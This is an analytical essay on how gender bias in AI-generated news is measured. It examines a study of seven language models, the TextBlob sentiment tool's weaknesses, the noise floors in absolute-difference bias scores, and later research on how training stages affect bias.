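| Model | Score | Published female-lower share | Lower share, as a percentage of all pairs | Average signed difference |
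|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.2407 | 73.89% | 39.6% | −7.3 points |
| GPT-2 | 0.3201 | 69.24% | 38.0% | −1.0 points |
| GPT-3-curie | 0.1860 | 56.04% | 33.0% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-3-davinci | 0.1686 | 56.12% | 32.2% | −0.7 points |
| ChatGPT | 0.1536 | 56.63% | 32.2% | −0.4 points |
| Cohere | 0.1965 | 59.36% | 33.7% | −0.4 points |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.2304 | 62.26% | 35.9% | −0.4 points |

The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 1 point on these averages. Only Grover, a model from 2019, clearly used a smaller share of female words than the journalists. The other six models were close to the journalists on average but often differed from them on individual stories.

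Fang and colleagues' analysis of topics is consistent with this. They used software to sort the sentences into 250 topics and counted a topic as female if an unusually large number of its sentences were female under the majority rule. One female topic covers art and family. They then compared the share of female topics in each pair, this time without requiring the reference article to have any. The generated article had a lower share than the reference article in 25.86 percent of pairs for ChatGPT and 41.33 percent for GPT-2, with the other models in between.

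An average near zero doesn't prove that a model treats women fairly. Steen and Markert showed this by building a deliberately sexist program for summarizing news. For sports articles, it picked the three sentences with the most male words, and for family articles, the three with the most female words. Steen and Markert measured bias by pooling the words from all the summaries and comparing the female share with an even split. On one collection, the sexist program scored 0.02 and a program that picked sentences at random scored 0.15. The sexist program looked less biased because its extra female words in family stories made up for the missing ones in sports.

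Using the source articles as the standard lowered the random program's score to 0.02 and raised the sexist program's to 0.10. But a third program, which ignored gender and took more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, scored 0.14. Fang and colleagues' absolute difference avoids some of this problem because opposite changes in different articles can't cancel out, but it also counts random variation as bias. A researcher could avoid both problems by reporting the average signed difference separately for sports, politics, business and other subjects.

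The hostile prompts, which asked for androcentric journalism, test whether the measure responds to sexism. With these prompts, ChatGPT's female-lower share rose from 56.63 to 63.59 percent, and the average decrease in those articles grew from 24.50 to 32.85 points. For the other six models, the size of the decrease didn't change significantly, and LLaMA-7B's female-lower share dropped from 62.26 to 54.82 percent. Fang and colleagues suggest that the early models Grover and GPT-2 had little understanding of biased language. The ChatGPT result is less certain than it looks because it rests on 412 pairs from the minority of requests the model accepted, and those headlines may have differed from the rest.

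### Pronoun counts from 2023

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' pronoun counts are a second measurement from the same period. They used software to label the grammatical gender of each pronoun, then compared totals for the journalists and each model instead of comparing articles pair by pair. The journalists used 1.71 male pronouns for each female one, so 36.9 percent of their gendered pronouns were female. The share was 34.6 to 35.0 percent for the four LLaMA models, 36.5 percent for Mistral 7B and 37.9 percent for Falcon 7B.

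The models therefore widened the gap by at most 2.3 points, which is small compared with the imbalance already in the newspaper text. The generic "he" may account for part of that increase.

These were all base models, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. *More of the Same* (2025) asked newer models for biographies of people in various occupations without specifying gender. A large share of the biographies were about women, but the models still used different words to describe women and men.

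## Scoring the sentiment of a sentence

After sorting the sentences by gender, Fang and colleagues scored their sentiment with TextBlob, a free Python package. According to TextBlob's *Advanced Usage* page, the default method uses a dictionary of scored words, and the alternative is a classifier trained on film reviews. The classifier returns a label with probabilities instead of a score from -1 to 1, so Fang and colleagues almost certainly used the dictionary.

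### How TextBlob reaches a score

The dictionary has about 2,900 entries, nearly all of them adjectives. Tom De Smedt and Walter Daelemans made it for an earlier package called Pattern, and TextBlob reuses it. According to Moro's *Counting Feeling*, they collected the 1,000 most frequent adjectives in online Dutch book reviews, scored them by hand, and then did the same for other languages, including English. The software distributor Debian publishes a copy of the file, *en-sentiment.xml*, in which "accurate" has a score of 0.4, "accomplished" 0.2, "absurd" -0.5 and "abhorrent" -0.7. A note at the top gives an accuracy of 75 percent on film reviews. Reviewers state their opinions openly, which news reporters mostly avoid, so the accuracy on news could be quite different.

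A walkthrough of the code, *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, sets out the rules:

1. TextBlob looks up each word and ignores any that the dictionary lacks. If a word has several meanings with different scores, TextBlob uses their average.
2. It adjusts a word's score for the words just before it. An intensifier multiplies the score, so "very" raises "good" from 0.7 to 0.91. A negation such as "not" multiplies it by -0.5, so "not accurate" scores -0.2.
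3. It averages the adjusted scores. If it has found no listed words, the sentence scores 0.

The sentence "She gave the committee an accurate account of an absurd decision" contains two listed words, "accurate" (0.4) and "absurd" (-0.5), so its score is (0.4 - 0.5) ÷ 2 = -0.05. The sentence describes her favorably, but it scores slightly below neutral because the decision was bad.

A second example is "The inspector called her management of the clinic very good and the complaints against her absurd." Here "very good" contributes 0.91 and "absurd" contributes -0.5, for an average of about 0.21. The sentence would have scored 0.91 if it had ended after "very good", so the second half removes most of the score even though it also favors her.

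The negation rule is fragile and can give two sentences with the same meaning scores that differ by 0.6 points. "Her lawyer said the report was not accurate" scores -0.2, but "Her lawyer said it was not an accurate report" scores 0.4, because an unlisted word of two or more letters, in this case "an", cancels the negation.

Such errors are large compared with the range of scores in real articles, so a single phrase can determine how favorable an article appears toward women. In Fang and colleagues' reference articles, 80 percent of the average scores for women lie between -0.05 and 0.26. If an article has four female sentences, one scoring 0.91 and the others 0, its average is 0.23, near the top of that range.

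### Tone and attitude

Even a program that applied these rules perfectly would be measuring the tone of the words. A study of bias needs to know the writer's attitude toward the person, and the two often differ:

| Sentence | Listed words | Score | What it conveys about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge said she had survived an abhorrent attack. | abhorrent | -0.70 | She was the victim of a crime. |
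| Police said a burglar stabbed her at home. | none | 0.00 | She was the victim of a crime. |
| Colleagues called her abrupt. | abrupt | -0.13 | Her colleagues disliked her manner. |
| The coach said she was very good for a girl. | very good | 0.91 | The coach expects little of girls. |

The first sentence has the lowest score, although it is sympathetic to her. The second reports a similar crime but scores neutral because the dictionary has few verbs. The third is the only one that criticizes her, but it scores close to neutral because TextBlob averages the dictionary's scores for the four meanings of "abrupt". The dictionary gives -0.5 for a brusque manner and 0 for the other three meanings, such as a steep slope. The condescending sentence gets the highest score.

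The dictionary also contains some odd scores. Moro quotes an entry that gives "airheaded" 0.5, the same as "able". Moro also found that "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" get the same score because TextBlob doesn't account for who feels what about whom. Both score -0.15, the average of 0.5 for "love" and -0.8 for "hate".

### Higher scores alongside stereotypes

Text about women can get a higher sentiment score than text about men and still stereotype women. In *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Huang (2024) asked GPT-4 for short student evaluations of two invented university teachers, Mary Woods and John Woods. The model wrote 30 for each teacher in each of six subjects, 360 in all. For each subject, Huang took the ten adjectives most typical of each teacher's evaluations and scored the lists with TextBlob. Mary's adjectives scored higher in five of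 the six subjects, with the widest gap in engineering (0.260 to 0.130). John's scored slightly higher in foreign languages (0.202 to 0.188).

The engineering evaluations also followed a familiar stereotype. GPT-4 used "available", meaning approachable, 12 times for Mary and twice for John. It used "admirable" six times for John, mostly about his teaching skill, intellect or commitment to students, and once for Mary, about her teaching style.

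Averaging over each word's meanings, TextBlob's dictionary scores "accessible" at 0.375 and "accomplished" at 0.2. A writer who calls women accessible and men accomplished can therefore appear to favor women.

The size of Huang's gaps means little because the scores are for lists of adjectives, not whole evaluations. John's engineering list includes "many", "online" and "same", which don't describe a teacher. The lists show only that stereotyped words for women can have positive scores, so a high average doesn't rule out bias.

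### What other tools measure

Fang and colleagues list their reliance on a single sentiment tool as a limitation and suggest combining several. This would reduce errors peculiar to one tool, such as TextBlob's error on "not an accurate report". It would help less in detecting condescension if all the tools measured tone, but researchers can also choose from several other kinds of measure.

**Trained sentiment classifiers** learn from examples that people have labeled positive or negative. The better ones process the whole sentence, so they can learn that "not an accurate report" is a criticism. Some take a person's name along with the sentence and estimate the attitude toward that person only, which is closer to what a bias study needs. But a classifier's scores depend on its training examples. Moro ran a dry academic sentence about sentiment analysis through both of TextBlob's methods. The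 dictionary method scored it 0 because it found no listed words, while the classifier, which was trained on film reviews, gave it a 99 percent probability of being positive.

**Regard** is the attitude a text conveys toward a group of people. "The shoplifter was delighted with her haul" is cheerful in tone but low in regard, since it presents the woman as a thief. Sheng, Chang and colleagues introduced the measure in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) because sentiment scores often missed this attitude. They had people label machine-written sentences for regard and trained a classifier on the labels. In Huang's summary of their results, text about occupations was more negative toward women than toward men. Like tone, regard depends partly on the facts of a story, so researchers would still need a reference article.

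**Toxicity** covers rudeness, disrespect and profanity. Fang and colleagues measured it with Detoxify, a package that scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and reported results similar to those for sentiment. Toxicity scores are useful for finding abuse, but news articles contain little of it outside quotations. A toxicity tool could easily give "Very good for a girl" a low score because it has no rude words.

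Agency measures assess whether a text portrays someone as acting and deciding or as helping and being pleasant. Huang cites research by Madera and colleagues (2009), who found that descriptions of people in professional settings tended to use "agentic" words such as "leader" for men and "communal" words such as "compassionate" for women. Both words are compliments, so sentiment scores can't reliably separate them. Similarly, "She led the talks" and "She assisted at the talks" differ in agency but hardly in tone. To measure agency, researchers can count words of each type or score verbs by how much control they give the subject. A low agency score doesn't prove bias, because the text may accurately describe someone who had a supporting role.

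Sentiment scores can detect bias that takes the form of weaker praise. Huang also cites Dutt and colleagues (2016), who found that women applying for postdoctoral fellowships were less likely than men to get recommendation letters rated excellent rather than good. A dictionary that scores "excellent" above "good" could detect such a difference.

**Language models as judges** can rate bias directly when a researcher gives them a sentence or article, a definition of bias and a rating scale. A current model would easily identify what is wrong with "very good for a girl". But the rating depends on the model and the instructions, as Wessel and colleagues' experiment showed, and a model may rate its own writing differently from a journalist's. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's ratings with human ratings, and the two don't always agree.

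### Gender bias inside the tools

A scoring tool can itself treat women and men differently. The best-known test of this is Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). They used templates to write 8,640 short sentences, including pairs such as "This woman feels angry" and "This man feels angry", which differ only in the person's gender. They then collected scores from 219 systems that research teams had built for a competition on rating emotion in tweets.

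Most systems consistently gave one gender higher scores, though the differences were usually below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For anger and joy, more systems gave the higher scores to sentences about women, while for fear, more gave them to sentences about men. On TextBlob's scale, which is twice as wide, a difference of 0.03 would be 0.06, or about a fifth of the range containing 80 percent of the reference articles' scores for women.

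These systems are eight years old, so the figures don't measure the bias of current classifiers or language models. But a researcher can easily repeat the test by swapping the gendered words in a sample of the study's own sentences, scoring both versions with the chosen tool and comparing the results.

TextBlob should do well on this test. Its dictionary is nearly all adjectives, so changing "she" to "he" rarely changes a word that it scores. Any gender bias is more likely to come from the scores it gives adjectives that writers use more for one gender, such as "accessible" and "accomplished". Swapping pronouns wouldn't reveal that bias, because the adjectives stay the same.

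### When pairing cancels an error

Comparing each generated article with a reference article removes some of these errors. If a tool's score is the actual tone plus an error, then:

signed difference = (generated tone − reference tone) + (generated error − reference error)

Scoring errors cancel when they are equal in both articles. Suppose a tool scores every female sentence 0.03 too low. If the actual averages are 0.10 in the reference article and 0.04 in the generated one, the measured averages are 0.07 and 0.01. The signed difference, generated minus reference, is -0.06 either way.

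The errors don't cancel if they depend on wording that differs between the two articles. A reporter might write, "The judge said she had survived an abhorrent attack", which scores -0.7. If the model leaves out "abhorrent", its sentence scores 0, and the signed difference is 0.7 in the model's favor, although neither sentence is negative about her.

General differences in style can have the same effect. Suppose the reporter and the model each write four female sentences, and "accurate" is the only listed word either uses. The reporter uses it in one sentence and the model in two, so their averages are 0.10 and 0.20. The model appears more favorable to women only because it uses more adjectives. If it also does this in sentences about men, comparing the female and male differences will remove the effect. If it adds adjectives mainly for women, the effect will remain, and the extra adjectives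 may themselves be a bias worth studying.

A classifier's gender bias may not cancel out in the comparison, even if it is constant for each word. If a classifier lowers its score a little for every "she" or "her", the error grows with the number of these pronouns. The models that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested used more pronouns than the journalists did, so such a classifier could score the models' sentences about women lower for that reason alone.

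Pairing also can't reveal a bias that the sentiment tool misses. If the reporter writes "The coach said she was very good" and the model's version adds "for a girl", TextBlob gives both sentences 0.91. The signed difference is zero, although only the model's version is condescending.

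## From sentence scores to a bias score, and the results for seven models

Once every female and male sentence has a sentiment score, Fang and colleagues score each pair of articles and then average the pair scores:

S(h, o) = max( |F_h − F_o| , |M_h − M_o| )

model's score = sum of S(h, o) over all pairs ÷ N

S(h, o) is the score for one pair, h is the generated article and o is its reference article. F is the average sentiment score of an article's female sentences, M is the average for its male sentences, and N is the number of pairs. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, and "max" means the larger of the two values.

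Suppose a reference article has three female sentences that score 0.30, 0 and 0, and two male sentences that score 0.10 and 0.30. Its averages are 0.10 for women and 0.20 for men. The generated article has two female sentences that score 0.20 and −0.12, and three male sentences that score 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20, so its averages are 0.04 and 0.30. The signed differences are −0.06 for women and +0.10 for men. The pair's score is the larger absolute difference, 0.10, which comes entirely from the model making the sentences about men more positive.

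Because the score is unsigned, Fang and colleagues add two figures for women only. The female-lower share is the percentage of pairs in which the generated article's female sentences have a lower average than the reference article's. The mean fall is the average signed difference for women across only those pairs. The table adds two more invented pairs to the first one.

| Pair | Signed difference, women | Signed difference, men | Pair score | Lower for women? |
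|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.06 | +0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| B | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.14 | No |
| C | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.20 | Yes |

The model's score is (0.10 + 0.14 + 0.20) ÷ 3, or about 0.147. Its female-lower share is two out of three, or 66.7 percent. Its mean fall is (−0.06 − 0.20) ÷ 2, or −0.13. Pair B, where the model wrote more favorably about women, has no effect on the mean fall.

### The sentiment results

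These are the published results, with the number of pairs behind each figure in brackets.

| Model | Bias score | Female-lower share | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.1483 (5,105) | 42.55% (1,081) | −0.1441 (460) |
| GPT-2 | 0.1701 (4,456) | 51.33% (1,087) | −0.1799 (558) |
| GPT-3-curie | 0.1487 (3,053) | 40.30% (871) | −0.1243 (351) |
| GPT-3-davinci | 0.1416 (3,567) | 41.80% (976) | −0.1350 (408) |
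| ChatGPT | 0.1399 (3,362) | 39.50% (914) | −0.1321 (361) |
| Cohere | 0.1396 (4,711) | 45.85% (1,457) | −0.1458 (668) |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.1549 (2,527) | 48.85% (741) | −0.1488 (362) |

GPT-2 is clearly the worst on all three figures. Cohere, ChatGPT and GPT-3-davinci do best on the main score, but they are too close to rank against each other. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, which show the margin of error from having a limited number of pairs, are 0.1356 to 0.1436 for Cohere, 0.1354 to 0.1444 for ChatGPT and 0.1371 to 0.1461 for GPT-3-davinci.

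The second column covers far fewer pairs than the first (914 versus 3,362 for ChatGPT), presumably because the female-lower share requires female sentences in both articles. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they calculate the main score when one article has no female sentences, but for most pairs the score probably uses only male sentences.

Fang and colleagues compare the falls with the spread of scores among the reference articles. Eighty percent of those articles' average scores for women lie between −0.05 and 0.26, a range 0.31 wide. The smallest mean fall, GPT-3-curie's, is 40 percent of that range, and GPT-2's is 58 percent. Fang and colleagues conclude that the articles whose scores fell are considerably more negative about women than the journalists' versions.

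### Toxicity and topics

Fang and colleagues repeated the calculation with toxicity scores. ChatGPT had the lowest toxicity bias, 0.0209, and GPT-2 the highest, 0.0691. ChatGPT's sentences about women were more toxic than the journalist's in 29.10 percent of pairs, compared with 59.52 percent for GPT-2. In those pairs, the average increase was 0.0225 for ChatGPT and 0.0946 for GPT-2. Both increases are large compared with the scores of the newspaper articles, 80 percent of which lie between 0 and 0.02 for women, but small on a scale that runs to 1.

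The topic measure works much like the word-share measure, with female and male topics in place of words. In ChatGPT's articles, for example, the female topic of art and family had 559 female sentences, 80 male ones and 473 that were neither. For each article, Fang and colleagues calculate:

female topic share = female topics' share of the article ÷ (female topics' share + male topics' share)

A model's topic score is the average absolute difference in this share between the two articles in a pair. The models rank differently on this measure. GPT-3-davinci has the lowest score, 0.2368, followed by the much smaller Grover (0.2377) and Cohere (0.2385). ChatGPT is fourth at 0.2452, and GPT-2 is again last at 0.2909. ChatGPT still does best on the two figures about women. Its female topic share was lower than the journalist's in the fewest pairs, and the average drop in those pairs was the smallest,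 at 26.67 percentage points, compared with 43.80 for GPT-2.

### The conclusions drawn from these results

Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models show substantial gender bias and that each model's articles discriminate notably against women. They base this on the results for sentiment, toxicity, topics and word shares. Even ChatGPT, which had the lowest female-lower share, wrote more negatively about women than the journalist did in roughly two of every five comparable pairs, and the falls in sentiment were large by newspaper standards. For six of the seven models, though, sentiment toward women fell in fewer than half of the comparable pairs. They advise publishers to have people review AI-written text for bias before publication, and to use models to help writers instead of replacing them.

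They also conclude that bias generally decreases with model size. Among OpenAI's models, the sentiment score drops from 0.1701 for GPT-2, the smallest, to 0.1487 for GPT-3-curie and 0.1416 for the much larger GPT-3-davinci. Most of the drop comes between GPT-2 and GPT-3-curie, so they recommend choosing a model whose size suits the task rather than defaulting to the largest.

The pattern is weaker outside OpenAI's models. Grover scores better than LLaMA-7B and almost the same as GPT-3-curie, which is nearly nine times larger. Grover's specialization in news may matter more than its size. GPT-2 and the GPT-3 models also differ in age and training text, so size is only one possible explanation for the pattern even among OpenAI's models.

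### The claim about human feedback

The conclusion with the widest implications is that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces bias. Fang and colleagues say the clearest evidence is the comparison of ChatGPT with GPT-3-davinci. They say the two have the same architecture and size, but only ChatGPT was trained with human feedback. The comparison would be a good experiment if this training were the only difference.

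The sentiment scores give this claim little support, even ignoring other differences between the models. ChatGPT's score is better than GPT-3-davinci's by 0.0017, a gap that chance could easily produce, and on topics it is worse by 0.0084. The toxicity scores are stronger evidence. ChatGPT scores 0.0209 and GPT-3-davinci 0.0247, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. ChatGPT also did better on word shares.

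But the two models differ in several ways, and any of them could explain these gaps:

- **Size.** OpenAI has not disclosed the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT it sold to programmers in 2023. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) estimates from nearly 6,000 of its outputs that it uses around 7 billion parameters at a time. The total could be much higher if only part of the model runs for each word. The figure of 175 billion in Fang and colleagues' list is therefore uncertain.
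- **Training text.** OpenAI's model list, as copied on scuttle.klotz.me, describes the GPT-3.5 series, which includes gpt-3.5-turbo, as trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. GPT-3-davinci came out in 2020, so ChatGPT started from a different base model.
- **Worked examples.** Human-feedback training usually includes more than ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Only then did they train a second model on people's rankings of answers and use its scores to adjust the first. Either stage could change how a model writes about women.
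- **Following the prompt.** As a base model, GPT-3-davinci may have handled "write a news article" less reliably than ChatGPT, and an article that wanders from the headline will differ more from the reference article for both genders.

Outside researchers can't rerun the test on the original models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for GPT-3-curie and GPT-3-davinci.

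### Cleaner tests of later training

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 and InstructGPT versions with the same architecture, which is the comparison Fang and colleagues needed, though not on news. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on Winogender or CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias that use short sentences. This fits the news study, where ChatGPT's advantage over GPT-3-davinci is clearer for toxicity than for sentiment.

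*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, through its training. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy after each stage. The study compares the base model with copies made after training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that a computer can check. The four copies wrote 19,200 short narratives about people in 15 occupations.

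When the prompt stated the person's gender, the base model's narratives had similar sentiment scores for women and men. After the three later training stages, the scores for women were 0.89, 1.11 and 1.23 standard deviations below the base model's. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary.) The scores for men fell further, so the later training made narratives less positive about everyone, especially men. A female-lower share calculated by comparing the base model with the later versions would have reflected only the fall for women.

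When the prompt left gender out, the model produced female characters more often after later training. The odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men) rose to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times the base model's odds after the three stages of that training. Occupational stereotypes persisted. The odds that a secretary would be a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

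Most of the increase in female characters was already present after the first stage, which used example answers. The second stage is the closest to learning from people's preferences, and its additional effect is within the margin of error. The comparison with the base model is also weaker because the prompts differed. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a first-person story to continue, but asked the later copies for a narrative that covered, among other things, the person's challenges. That request could account for some of the drop in sentiment.

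*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that stereotypes form early in training and change little afterwards. The study tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training, measuring how often each gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that reversed the stereotype. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of the initial training on text. Across the models studied, overall bias stayed fairly stable through the later stages, with small shifts in some types of bias. The paper concludes that developers need to reduce bias during the initial training instead of relying on later corrections.

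These findings are compatible if later training mainly changes what a model writes when gender is explicit. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such training reduced open bias but left indirect forms in place. Weeber and colleagues also asked people and eleven models how socially close they could imagine being to invented individuals. Gender made no significant difference to the human ratings, but some models rated men up to 0.26 points lower than women on a seven-point scale. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a disadvantaged group triggers the socially acceptable answers that models learn in later training. A news model with this tendency could write warmly about a woman named in the headline and still make every unnamed engineer a man.

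Human feedback also varies between developers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines five reward models, which learn from people's preferences and then score another model's answers during training. On the Winogender test, the five didn't all lean toward the same gender. One of them, ArmoRM-8B, was almost neutral on that test but had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on another. Even a perfect comparison of ChatGPT with its base model would therefore be weak evidence about human feedback in general.

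### Prompts that asked for male-centered writing

Only ChatGPT refused any of the prompts for androcentric journalism, turning down 89.13 percent of them. Fang and colleagues attribute the refusals to human-feedback training. This part of their argument is more convincing than the comparison of scores, since a base model is unlikely to decline a request.

The table shows how the female-lower shares changed for sentiment and for topics.

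| Model | Sentiment, ordinary prompt | Sentiment, male-centered prompt | Topics, ordinary prompt | Topics, male-centered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 42.55% | 45.60% | 37.60% | 38.30% |
| GPT-2 | 51.33% | 53.90% | 41.33% | 45.29% |
| GPT-3-curie | 40.30% | 42.38% | 29.97% | 33.83% |
| GPT-3-davinci | 41.80% | 41.17% | 28.74% | 31.72% |
| ChatGPT | 39.50% | 47.40% | 25.86% | 59.97% |
| Cohere | 45.85% | 46.16% | 29.92% | 31.16% |
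| LLaMA-7B | 48.85% | 47.30% | 35.91% | 30.70% |

ChatGPT's sentiment share rose by 7.9 points, the largest change of any model. However, only 173 pairs remained after the refusals, and the rise was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a simple test. The mean fall in sentiment did not change significantly for any model. ChatGPT's went from −0.1321 to −0.1429.

The topics changed far more. ChatGPT's female-lower share for topics more than doubled, and the average drop in those pairs grew from 26.67 to 47.91 points. The average drop also grew significantly for the other six models, by between 2.89 and 11.26 points. Fang and colleagues conclude that once a hostile prompt gets past ChatGPT's refusals, ChatGPT follows it more closely than the other models do, and that malicious users could exploit this. Some of the change may come from articles about male dominance,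 and the headlines ChatGPT accepted may not be typical.

Prompting the models for sexist text barely changed the sentiment scores. The models may have written less about women without describing them more harshly. Or they may have written about women in a more sexist way, but in words that TextBlob scores as neutral or positive.

A newer experiment suggests that a measure of agency can detect changes of this kind. For *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of AI-assisted student writing, researchers had a language model write essays about men and women from biographies, 400 for each combination of gender and prompt. They measured the share of agentic sentences in each essay. With a neutral prompt, the average share was 61.0 percent for men and 59.1 percent for women. With a biased prompt, it was 63.1 percent for men and 28.8 percent for women.

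## What the sentiment scores do and do not show

Fang and colleagues count their sentiment results as evidence that all seven models are biased against women. Judging that claim requires knowing what an unbiased model would have scored on the same measures. We can estimate this from the published averages, counts and confidence intervals. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are new analysis of the published figures, not results from the study.

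### How an unbiased writer would score

Suppose a model has no gender bias, but the sentiment of its articles differs from the reporter's by chance. In each pair, the model's female sentences are equally likely to score 0.15 lower than the reporter's, the same, or 0.15 higher. Its male sentences vary in the same way, independently of the female ones. The average signed difference is zero for both genders.

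The bias score for each pair is the larger of the two genders' absolute differences in sentiment score, so it is zero only when neither score changes. That happens in one pair out of nine. The other eight each have a bias score of 0.15, so the model's average is 0.133 rather than zero. ChatGPT's published score is 0.1399.

The noise floor is the bias score that an unbiased writer would still receive because short texts vary by chance. It arises because absolute differences can't cancel out, and taking the larger of two differences raises it further. With women's scores alone, the average in this example would be 0.10.

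Real differences come in many sizes. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, with the same standard deviation, s, for women and men. If the two genders' differences are also independent, the expected score is:

noise floor = 2s ÷ √π ≈ 1.13s

The formula follows because the larger of |a| and |b| always equals half of |a + b| plus half of |a − b|. Both a + b and a − b have a standard deviation of s√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable centered on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. If an article's cheerfulness raises the scores for women and men together, the floor is lower, but never below 0.80s.

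An s of 0.124 is enough to produce a score of 0.14 without any bias. Judging by the newspaper articles, this is a modest amount of variation. Eighty percent of their average scores for women fall between −0.05 and 0.26, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 if the scores are roughly normal. The difference between two randomly chosen newspaper articles on unrelated stories would then have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

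The floor also depends on article length. Suppose the scores of individual sentences have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the reference article has four female sentences. If the generated article also has four, s is 0.18. If it has only two, s is 0.22, and the floor rises by about a fifth even though the model treats women no differently. The seven models' articles differ widely in average length, so their floors probably differ too.

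Other measures of bias have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied scores that summarize how unequally a model performs for different groups of people, such as the largest gap between any group and the average. They proved that several of these scores overstate the true inequality, and simulations showed the same for the rest. In one simulation, a model was exactly 80 percent accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance between groups was zero. They ran it 1,000 times, resampling the data each time to calculate 95 percent confidence intervals. The ordinary interval never included zero, while the interval from their corrected method included it in 99.7 percent of runs.

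The confidence interval for ChatGPT's score shows how precisely the study measured the average absolute difference. That average still includes the noise floor, so the interval's distance from zero is not evidence of bias.

Signed and absolute averages can differ widely, as Fang and colleagues' results on race show. They counted words associated with White, Black and Asian people. ChatGPT's average absolute change was 23.31 percentage points. Its average signed change was +2.35 points for White people, −1.93 for Black people and −0.42 for Asian people, the last within the margin of error. The shifts for White and Black people were real, but only about a tenth the size of the absolute score. The study does not report signed averages for sentiment toward women.

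### Averaging only the falls

The mean fall averages only the pairs whose scores fell, so it must be negative for any writer whose articles ever score lower for women, even one who favors women overall.

Under the same assumptions as before, an unbiased writer's mean fall would be about −0.80s. An s of 0.166 reproduces ChatGPT's −0.1321.

That is higher than the 0.124 that reproduces ChatGPT's main score, but the two can be reconciled. The main score covers 3,362 pairs, and only 914 of them count toward the figures for women. If the other 2,448 compare only male sentences, their noise floor is 0.80s instead of 1.13s, because there is no second difference to choose from. If all 914 pairs also compare male sentences, the floor for the whole set is about 0.89s. An s of 0.16 then gives a bias score of 0.142 and a mean fall of −0.128, close to ChatGPT's 0.1399 and −0.1321. A model that favors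 neither gender could have produced both numbers.

This doesn't prove that ChatGPT was unbiased. Its differences could include real bias that varies by story, such as a harsher tone toward women in politics and a kinder one toward mothers. The two figures can't separate bias of this kind from chance.

Two newspaper articles on unrelated stories would differ in score by about 0.137 on average, slightly more than ChatGPT's mean fall. Only GPT-2's fall is well above that level. Fang and colleagues call the falls considerable because they are large compared with the range that holds 80 percent of the newspaper scores. By that standard, two unrelated newspaper articles would also seem to differ considerably in their attitude to women.

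The normal distribution is only an approximation for these falls. The confidence interval for ChatGPT's mean fall implies that individual falls have a standard deviation of about 0.135, whereas the normal assumption gives 0.100. There were therefore probably many small falls and a few very large ones, as one would expect from a tool that can score a whole sentence −0.7 for the word "abhorrent". If the falls follow an exponential distribution, which has this shape, half of them are smaller than about 0.09.

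### Did sentiment toward women fall?

The female-lower share is more informative about direction, and it is below 50 percent for six of the seven models. ChatGPT's sentiment toward women was lower than that of the paired human-written article in 361 of 914 pairs.

Scores fell by an average of 0.1321 in 361 pairs, for a total fall of about 47.7. If scores in the other 553 pairs rose by more than about 0.086 on average (47.7 ÷ 553), then ChatGPT wrote more positively about women overall than the journalists did. If they rose by an average of 0.1321, the average change across all 914 pairs was +0.028. Fang and colleagues don't give the average change for the 553 pairs, so the overall direction is unknown.

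They also don't show how many of the 553 pairs were ties, in which the score stayed the same. The last column of the table shows how common ties would have to be for rises and falls to be equally frequent.

| Model | Pairs that fell | Other pairs | Average rise in other pairs that would offset the falls | Ties needed for equal rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 460 | 621 | 0.107 | 15% |
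| GPT-2 | 558 | 529 | 0.190 | Not possible |
| GPT-3-curie | 351 | 520 | 0.084 | 19% |
| GPT-3-davinci | 408 | 568 | 0.097 | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 361 | 553 | 0.086 | 21% |
| Cohere | 668 | 789 | 0.123 | 8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 362 | 379 | 0.142 | 2% |

Most ties would come from pairs in which TextBlob found no scored words in the female sentences of either article, so that both averages are zero. If zero averages were equally common in ChatGPT's articles and the newspapers', and occurred independently, a tie rate of 21 percent would require 46 percent of the articles to average exactly zero. That seems high but not impossible, because TextBlob's dictionary is nearly all adjectives and many articles have only one or two female sentences.

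Sentiment toward women probably rose more often than it fell for ChatGPT, the two GPT-3 models, Grover and Cohere. For GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, the numbers of rises and falls are close enough that chance could explain the difference. A general rise would fit the more positive tone that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found in machine-written news.

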